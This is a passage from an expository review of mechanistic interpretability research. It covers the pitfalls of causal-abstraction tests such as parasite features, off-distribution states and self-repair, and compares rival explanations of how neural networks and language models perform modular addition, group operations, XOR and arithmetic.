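No researcher would propose that rule as an explanation, so finding it does little harm. The second experiment concerned a more plausible hypothesis, taken from a benchmark for interpretability methods, that language models add two-digit numbers using a carry variable. This variable records whether the last digits add up to more than 9, as they do in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. Copying it from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, solves over 99% of such sums, but rotations had failed to find the variable in it. The more flexible map seemed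 to find it, most clearly in layer 20.

The same kind of map could also be trained to change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps gave the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time, even though carrying always changes a sum by 10 and no sensible algorithm would use it to add 3 or 7. In a separate test on the same model, a similar map used a review's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether the model judged the review positive. On average, this made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

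They also moved states to points throughout the map's two dimensions and recorded the answers. States with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

As a further control, removing the two dimensions from the model's state lowered accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model can therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. It may still have a real carry variable, for example in a non-linear form that this map can't find.

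Parasite features can occur without the disconnected and dormant parts that make up the illusion in GPT-2. The model may use the discriminative direction for another task, as it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction can also be active on ordinary inputs, as the number direction is whenever a subject is plural. Removing a disconnected part would therefore not expose every parasite feature. Wu and colleagues' defence also helps less here, because the problem is that the map joins two things the model keeps separate, whether or not later layers ignore one of them.

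### States outside the normal range

In the copying network, the swap along the diagonal sets the hidden units to 3, 2 and 1, a state that no input produces. But swapping the third unit also gives a state that no input produces, 1, 0 and 5, although each value comes from a real run.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily an intervention can move a layer outside its ordinary states. Suppose those states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of one ordinary state, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. In experiments, three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, all moved states away from their normal distribution.

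Such a state may be harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. It is more of a problem if it activates a unit that ordinary inputs leave at 0. In the paper's example, a small network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. An input belongs to A if three hidden units add up to more than 0, and to B otherwise. A researcher takes the average difference between the A states and the B states in the previous layer and adds it to each B state.

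| Input | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B input after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B input after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both B inputs as A. The second B input is classified through the first unit, like an ordinary A input. The first B input is classified only through the third unit, which is inactive on all four original inputs. A researcher who looked only at the classifications would probably assume that both changes worked the same way.

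An unusual state can also seem harmless until something else changes. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context must normally be above 1 to produce a third class, C. With the changed first B input, it only has to be above 0.75. Testing the change in one context would not reveal this, and nobody can test every context.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the search that grows as a changed state moves away from ordinary states in which the algorithm's variables have the same values. In an experiment with a language model, a small penalty brought the changed states closer to normal without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial networks, the penalty also helped the learned map work on classes outside its training data. But keeping states closer to normal doesn't rule out hidden routes, because a parasite feature can move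 the model into a state that it often reaches from other inputs.

### Real causes that look idle

Researchers can also overlook a real cause. Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. When researchers remove it, later layers add 7 points more than usual, so the score falls by only 3. The layer seems unimportant, although it supplied 10 points in the ordinary run.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues observed this effect, known as self-repair, in 2023, when they removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. The later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and might be expected to produce backups. Makelov and colleagues note that swapping whole components can miss real causes because of self-repair.

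A researcher can test for self-repair by removing the layer and holding the later layers at their values from the ordinary run. In the example, the score would then fall by the full 10 points. This measures the layer's direct contribution, but not what the model would do without it, because the later layers can no longer respond.

Self-repair also weakens the evidence from removing the supposed carry variable. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that accuracy might have stayed high because other parts of the model compensated. The maps that changed sums by 3 or 7 are stronger evidence because self-repair doesn't explain why they worked.

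### Controlling an output and producing it

A direction can control a network's output if some change along it would alter the output as predicted. The claim that the network produces its output using that direction goes further, because it also requires that differences along the direction help explain the network's ordinary outputs. An engineer who only wants to steer a model may not need this further claim, but someone who says that a model adds by carrying does.

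Causal abstraction tests for control, so a parasite feature can pass. Reversing the swap doesn't help much either. In the copying network, copying the diagonal position from the run on 1 into the run on 5 changes the output from 5 to 1, as if the diagonal normally carried the input. Other checks tell us more:

| Check | What a favourable result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| swap the whole component that contains the direction | the component passes on the relevant information in ordinary runs | which direction within it matters |
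| swap only the part of the direction that affects the next layer | the effect doesn't depend on a disconnected part | whether the map has linked unrelated features |
| compare the changed states and active units with ordinary ones | the swap doesn't depend on units that are normally silent | whether these inputs ever lead to such states |
| train the same kind of map to produce an absurd effect, and find that it fails | the map isn't flexible enough to produce any effect one asks for | whether the network uses the direction |
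| remove the direction and find that performance falls | the network needs something in that direction for the task | what it needs it for |
| remove a part while holding later layers fixed | the part contributes directly to the output | how later layers would normally respond |

It also helps to find the direction without using its effect on the answer. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Swapping along it removed 111.5% of the preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues had already traced a path from the sentence to the answer, identifying the heads that write the order of the names to the residual stream and the heads that use it to choose a name. The swap therefore tested one step in that path.

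## Rival algorithms for one network: the case of modular addition

Even a careful trace of one path through GPT-2 leaves most of the model unexamined. A small network that only does arithmetic is easier to examine fully, so researchers have made modular addition a standard test case. They have still published several different accounts of the algorithm these networks learn.

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. In addition modulo p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by p. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

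### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Since the network could now answer pairs it had not been trained on, it must have learned more than a list of answers.

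Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. Pick a frequency k and let w = 360k/p degrees. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
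4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

For p = 5 and k = 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 sits at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809 and a sine of (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588. These values belong to an angle of 144 degrees, which is where 2 sits. The scores for all five answers are:

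| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more modulo 113, because at k = 1 the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, and a little noise could reverse the order. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −1.97.

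### Weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the weights. The table that converts input numbers into activations consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The weights from the hidden layer to the outputs could be approximated with an error of less than 0.55% using ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

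They then measured the hidden layer's activity along those ten directions. In each case, the sine or cosine of w(a + b) accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely matched formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, including products of the two inputs' values.

Finally, they changed the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss (the error score used in training) by 70%. Replacing the 433 units' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing the ten directions from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

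The explanation also revealed progress during training that test accuracy didn't show. With all but the five frequencies removed from its outputs, the network started to improve on the task thousands of steps before its ordinary test accuracy jumped. The mechanism had formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, which training later removed.

This is strong evidence that the network computes the sine and cosine of the combined angle and that its answers depend on them. The evidence about how it computes them is weaker, because a formula that fits the hidden units' activations doesn't show which earlier steps produced those activations. Later disputes have mostly been about those steps.

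### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) called this procedure the clock and described a rival. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, which can multiply information from one input by information from the other. The second gave every input the same fixed attention weight, so it could not easily do the multiplication that the clock requires. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

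According to Zhong and colleagues, the second network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Modulo 5, three pairs with the answer 2 give:

| Inputs | Combined angle (clock) | Direction of midpoint (pizza) | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 144° | 72° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 144° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | 252° | 0.81 |

The clock sends all three pairs to the same point. Their midpoints differ, but all lie on one line through the centre, since 72 and 252 degrees are opposite directions. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

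To read off the answer, the network has to treat opposite directions alike. It can do this by doubling the angle. Doubling 72° gives 144°, and doubling the opposite direction, 252°, gives 504°, which is 144° plus a full turn. The network can approximate this doubling using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of units can compute an absolute value, as in the handwritten equality network.

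The method works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. Using several circles helps, since numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with a single circle, it got only 32.8% of the sums right.

They used three main tests to tell the procedures apart. In the pizza procedure, only the midpoint matters, so a small change to the representation of a should have the same effect as the same change to that of b. The similarity between the two effects was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the other. The pizza's scores also contain an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means that this distance fully determines the right answer's score and 1 means that it is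 irrelevant, the network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the other got 0.85. Finally, they isolated each circle in the network with fixed attention and compared its outputs with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in those outputs, and the clock formula for about 75%.

Anyone testing only one hypothesis should worry about that 75%, because without the pizza formula for comparison, a researcher could easily have taken the clock for a rough but basically correct account of this network.

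Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set between the two extremes. Most of those with circular representations clearly matched either the clock or the pizza, but some seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. The two algorithms are rival accounts only of networks with circular representations, which were a minority of those trained. In the one-layer case, 34.31% of networks passed the test for circular representations, and at most 11.55% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

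Zhong and colleagues identified a pizza by the distance factor in a network's outputs, not by a particular circuit, so different series of steps can count as a pizza. They proved that this factor appears whenever a network adds sines and cosines of the two inputs in a way that treats both inputs alike.

### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of the same algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us break a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, since 91 is 7 × 13, we can find a sum modulo 91 from the sums modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23,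 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10.

A prime such as 59 can't be broken up like this, but waves can do something similar. Take a unit with frequency 17 modulo 59. Moving from 0 to 7 turns its angle by 17 × 7 = 119 steps of 1/59 of a circle, which is two full turns and one step. This puts 0 and 7 next to each other on the unit's circle, and the unit responds almost equally to 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. McCracken and colleagues call this run an approximate coset, by analogy with exact cosets, whose members share a remainder. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the answer is the number that fits all the groupings.

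McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that a few frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For modulus 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. Six would be enough for a modulus ten times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. The researchers also replaced the activity of first-layer units with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, which generally left accuracy intact. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact groups.

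The theory doesn't fully explain how a network's architecture affects the number of frequencies it uses. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs use every available frequency, or 29 for addition modulo 59. Adding layers or a learned representation reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

They describe their algorithm as a template that networks can fill in differently, just as two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. On this view, Zhong and colleagues were right that networks differ, but the networks differ only in how they fill in the template.

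In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and examined the sums that enter the hidden units, before the units turn negative values into 0. If the clock account were right, the sums in one of these networks would trace a circle. But in both networks, more than 99% of the variation for a given frequency lay in two dimensions and formed the filled disc of midpoints that the pizza account predicts.

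Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that if each hidden unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and the starting points of the two waves follow the same distribution, the units cannot form the clock's circle. They form the disc when the two starting points match, and otherwise a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. In hundreds of trained networks, transformers of both kinds mostly had matching starting points, while networks that received the two inputs side by side formed the torus. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

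### Multiplying without a multiplication step

Nanda and colleagues found products in the hidden units' outputs, whereas the disc appears in the sums of waves that go into those units. Both findings can be right, because passing a sum through a curved or bent function can create products. The simplest example is squaring, which gives (P + Q)² = P² + Q² + 2PQ. If P is cos(wa) and Q is cos(wb), the last term contains the product that the trigonometric identity needs, without a separate step to multiply the two inputs. Turning negative sums into 0 has a similar effect.

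*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this is enough for the whole task. In the network it considers, each hidden unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, each with a random starting point, and replaces negative sums with 0. The unit's output weights form a third wave, whose starting point is the sum of the other two. When the layer has many units, the contributions that depend on the random starting points average out. The remaining contributions favour c = a + b modulo p, and the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the layer grows.

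Trained networks also tend to have aligned starting points of this sort. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses this alignment to explain how units that each handle one frequency combine to compute the whole sum. The paper attributes the frequencies a network learns to its random initial weights, so two networks can use the same procedure with different frequencies.

The trigonometric account still describes what the hidden layer's outputs contain and how the network reads off the answer. The newer work changes the explanation of how the combined angle gets into those outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, says that a network need not literally implement the trigonometric formula. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still names trigonometric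 identities as the learned algorithm.

It is harder to say whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. The shape of a layer's states shows which inputs the layer keeps apart, but later layers could use those states in different ways. The two example networks also responded quite differently to small changes in one input, with similarities of 33% and 99%, and an account that treats the two as identical leaves this difference out.

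### Combining reshufflings

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, in which a network reads two reshufflings of five objects and outputs the single reshuffling equivalent to doing both. The 120 possible reshufflings form a mathematical group, and modular addition is the corresponding task for a simpler group.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the trigonometric account to groups in general. They claimed that networks represent each reshuffling as a matrix, used in place of a rotation, and combine reshufflings by multiplying their matrices. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and described a different algorithm based on cosets. One coset, for example, contains the 24 reshufflings that put the first object in third place. A network can narrow down the answer by identifying which of several overlapping cosets contain it.

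Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. (The lead author is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who replied to Makelov.) The network does use matrices, but they act on a small set of vectors and only rearrange them. With four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each reshuffling of the objects rearranges the corners. With five, they can be five equally spaced vectors in four dimensions. This explains why one group of researchers saw matrices and the other saw finite sets.

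The network can use the matrices without multiplying them. An idealised version of the circuit for five objects has a hidden unit for each ordered pair of the five vectors, and the two input reshufflings determine which units are active. Each active unit adds a quarter of its activation to the right answer's score. A wrong answer changes how the vectors pair up, so at least one active unit subtracts its full activation from that answer's score. The right answer therefore always gets the highest score.

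A simpler circuit handles whether a reshuffling is odd or even. Two units detect whether one input is odd and the other even. The circuit favours odd answers if so and even answers otherwise.

### Proofs of accuracy

Besides using the usual tests, Wu and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a network's mechanism should be able to prove something about its performance faster than by trying every input.

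Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network from the trained one. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer's score leads in the idealised network, and the most that the trained network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If that difference is too small to overturn the lead, the trained network must get the input right. The program counts only the inputs where it can prove this, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

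For reshufflings of five objects, the program ran three times as fast as a check of all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee this way from either of the earlier explanations.

This is a more demanding test than a good fit on average, since the program has to account for every gap between the explanation and the weights. Failures are harder to interpret. In the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be wrong, or the program may have overestimated the effect of small deviations. A proof also doesn't rule out other explanations, but it lets researchers compare them by how strong a guarantee each supports and how much computation that takes.

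### Counting every explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, suggests that the usual tests may not pick out a single account even in principle, so disputes like these may not just mean that nobody has found the right one yet. Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is addition modulo 2, so this is the smallest version of the task that Nanda and colleagues studied.

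The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first searched it for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and for consistent ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates. They then started from two algorithms and looked for mappings to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

| What they counted in the XOR network | Number found |
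|---|---|
| circuits that give every right answer on their own | 85 |
| readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| perfect mappings for the two algorithms | 159 |

One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then checks whether both are true. The other computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then checks whether either is true. Both mapped perfectly onto the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only these two in this network, although they counted 56 XOR formulas of the permitted depth.

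The problem grew with network size. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

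They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

These counts need some care because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on, a researcher could correctly find that value in either layer. An explanation also has few chances to fail when the network has only four basic inputs. Still, neither point explains why two different algorithms passed.

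### Stricter criteria or several descriptions

Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They suggest applying causal abstraction more fully, so that an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. This would rule out many circuits that merely reproduce the outputs, but it may not identify a unique algorithm, because unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task.

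They also mention a framework from Martina Vilas and colleagues, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation has to pass several kinds of test at several levels. Proofs of accuracy could be one kind, at least for larger tasks. Such proofs would not help with XOR, because it has only four inputs and all of them can easily be checked directly.

Another response is to accept more than one explanation of the same network. An engineer may not mind having several if each predicts what the network will do and shows how to control it. Physicists have long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

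Descriptions at different levels of detail can also be true together, as with the trained equality network. "The network narrows down the answer with a few frequencies" can be true of both a clock and a pizza. But the clock and the pizza are still incompatible with each other, because they predict different results for some interventions. Suppose a researcher reverses the sign of the combined vector on every circle just before the network reads off the answer. A pizza treats opposite directions alike, so its answer should stay the same. In a clock, every score would change sign, so the right answer would go from the highest score to the lowest. The abstract template doesn't predict which of these results will occur.

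The two XOR algorithms are equally detailed, so a difference in level can't reconcile them. The first algorithm's intermediate values distinguish the inputs 0, 0 from 1, 1 but treat 0, 1 and 1, 0 alike, and the second's do the reverse. If a hidden layer keeps all four inputs apart, each algorithm's mapping can ignore the distinction that the algorithm doesn't make. Both algorithms can then correctly predict the effects of the swaps that their own mappings allow. A researcher who has tested only one of them can say that the network can be controlled through that algorithm's variables, but needs evidence against the other before saying that the network computes XOR that way instead.

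## When a network follows the algorithm only in part

The small XOR networks matched two algorithms perfectly, but larger trained networks often don't match any proposed algorithm perfectly. Suppose swapping the partial sum in an adding network gives the predicted answer nine times out of ten. The network might follow the algorithm on most inputs and do something else on the rest, or it might follow a similar but different procedure on all inputs.

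Martin Davies gave a reason in 1989 to expect distributed networks to match algorithms imperfectly. In such a network, the pattern for an item shifts with its context, so the pattern for an opening B differs slightly between BAT and BUG. Strictly speaking, the 25 strings that begin with B then share no single state, so by his criterion the network embodies the rule for B only approximately.

How much this matters depends on what later layers do with the shift. Suppose two units record an opening B, with values of 1.0 and 0.2 in BAT but 1.0 and −0.1 in BUG. If later layers use only the first unit, the rule holds exactly. If they add half of the second unit's value to the first, they get 1.10 for BAT and 0.95 for BUG. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network still produces a "b" sound for both. But if the second unit fell to −1.2 in some other string, the total would be 0.4 and the network would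 not produce the "b" sound.

Later research partly answers Davies. In the trained equality network, a rotation separated the two relations from the rest of the activity, and every swap tested gave the predicted answer. A network with distributed coding can therefore get a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues list language-model studies that found linear variables for syntax, board games and the binding of properties to objects, which suggests that many contexts share a direction. However, a swap test usually compares only final answers, so it wouldn't distinguish 1.10 from 0.95. A network can get a perfect score and still embody the rule only approximately by Davies's stricter standard.

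### What a score of 90% leaves open

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) treats interchange intervention accuracy as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. To define such a measure, a researcher has to decide how to score the similarity between two outcomes, how often to try each intervention and how to combine the scores. A score of 90% therefore means little unless the reader knows which swaps were tested.

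The average also hides where the failures are. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) instead looks for the largest set of inputs on which the algorithm holds without exception. It links two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then searches for the largest group in which every input is linked to every other. The difference shows up with only ten inputs, which form 45 pairs:

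| Failures | Pairs that pass | Largest group without failures |
|---|---|---|
| one input fails with each of the other nine | 36 of 45 (80%) | 9 inputs |
| the inputs form five couples, and each input fails only with its partner | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5 inputs |

The second network has the higher average, but it follows the algorithm without exception on far fewer inputs. The first network can fairly be described as implementing A except on one particular input, whereas no description that simple is true of the second.

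*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applies this method to samples of 1,000 examples from a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, counting only examples that the network labels correctly. Because the search picks the group by which swaps worked, its members may have nothing else in common. Predicting whether a new input belongs to the group requires a description of it that doesn't mention the swaps.

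### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then tested seven hypotheses about each of its twelve layers. In three of them, the layer holds one particular number separately, in another three it holds the sum of a particular pair, and in the last it holds the full sum.

Up to layer 4, each number could be found separately, but by layer 11 only the full sum remained. Between these layers, the hypotheses about single numbers and pairs were only partly accurate. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second.

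The full-sum hypothesis scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the model had not yet added any of the numbers. Copying everything a layer holds about the three numbers also copies their sum, so this hypothesis can hardly fail. Pîslar and colleagues regard the hypothesis as trivial.

They conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The averages alone don't establish this, since each input could instead produce a blend of two states. To model the variation, they combine several algorithms into one whose intermediate step depends on the input. For example, it might start by adding the first two numbers on some inputs and the last two on others, and have no intermediate step on the rest.

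A combined model's faithfulness is measured by its interchange intervention accuracy, and its strength by the number of inputs to which it assigns an algorithm with an intermediate step. The two trade off, because a model with no intermediate steps can't be wrong about them. In experiments on addition and Boolean logic, combined models explained more inputs than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

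This scoring method handles a look-up table of the answers to all 1,000 sums well. The table has no partial sums, so the only faithful description would assign every input to the model without an intermediate step. That description would be perfectly faithful but have zero strength. The method is less reliable when a researcher assigns inputs to algorithms one at a time, because the assignment then becomes a look-up table too. A combined model is more convincing if a short rule determines which algorithm applies and the rule also works on inputs that weren't used to find it.

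### Many narrow rules

GPT-2 had special training in this task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The prompts were short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations and numbers up to 300.

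The researchers used activation patching to find the parts that matter. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. Blocks of ordinary units in the middle and late layers then produce the answer there. The researchers kept these parts and fixed the other components at their average activations. The right answer's score, relative to the highest score for any answer, stayed at 96% of its normal level on average. In the later blocks, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough.

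Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when its digits fit a template or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a unit to a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the unit most. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation this way.

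None of these rules alone could solve 226 − 68. Suppose one unit adds a little to the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another does so for answers from 130 to 160, and a third for answers ending in 8. The first and third both raise 158, 168 and 178, but of these the second raises only 158. The model picks the answer with the highest total, which is 158.

To test this account, the researchers switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than it fell on other prompts. Other rules presumably kept many answers right. Switching off units from several of the rules that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units for unrelated rules.

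The prompts the model got wrong had more relevant units on average than those it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't seem to explain the remaining errors. But the units' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower on the failed prompts, which suggests that the rules apply too weakly or miss some of the cases they should cover.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of sums. Each of these units is a common cause in many sums, so by Davies's criterion the model embodies many small rules but no single rule of subtraction. But collecting votes from fixed rules is also a procedure with intermediate values. A programmer could write it down and, if the rules covered every case, prove that it always works. The models fall short of an algorithm for subtraction mainly because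 their rules miss some cases, and less because they use many rules at once.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a more unified account for two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and for Llama 3.1 8B. When tested on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

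They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and around several circles. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is the number of steps in a full turn. A number a is represented by:

a, cos(360a/T), sin(360a/T) for each period T, with angles in degrees

The models then seem to add two numbers by combining their angles, much as in the clock procedure for modular addition. For 27 + 64:

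| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 64 | Combined angle | Possible answers up to 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 72° | numbers ending in 1 or 6 |
| 10 | 252° | 144° | 36° | numbers ending in 1 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 230.4° | 327.6° | 91 and 191 |

The position along the line could separate 91 from 191.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing GPT-J's state for the first number with the state the formula predicts. In runs that had started with a different first number, this raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's own state and 6.13 for a general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix. The helix did worse than that summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

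They then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. Blocks of ordinary units in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into the answer. The researchers selected about 1% of the units and replaced their inputs with fitted waves, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance obtained with the units' actual inputs.

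This account is still missing its central step, which is how the model combines the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified procedure.

The 96% in one study was measured by keeping a set of components with their real activations, whatever those components compute. The 75% in the other comes from replacing activity with a formula, which is a harder test of an explanation, so we can't compare the two figures to decide which account is better.

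The two accounts may describe some of the same units. For example, a unit that favours answers ending in 1 responds to one position on the circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features also matter, but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock could be one of several methods that a model uses together. The two accounts still lead to different predictions. If a model rotates a helix, changing the first number's angle should shift the answer by the same amount whatever the second number is, but if it relies on separate rules with gaps, the shift should fail for some combinations of numbers.

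All of these models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. A model that reads one digit at a time has to combine the digits and may well learn a different procedure.

### When a deviation is an error

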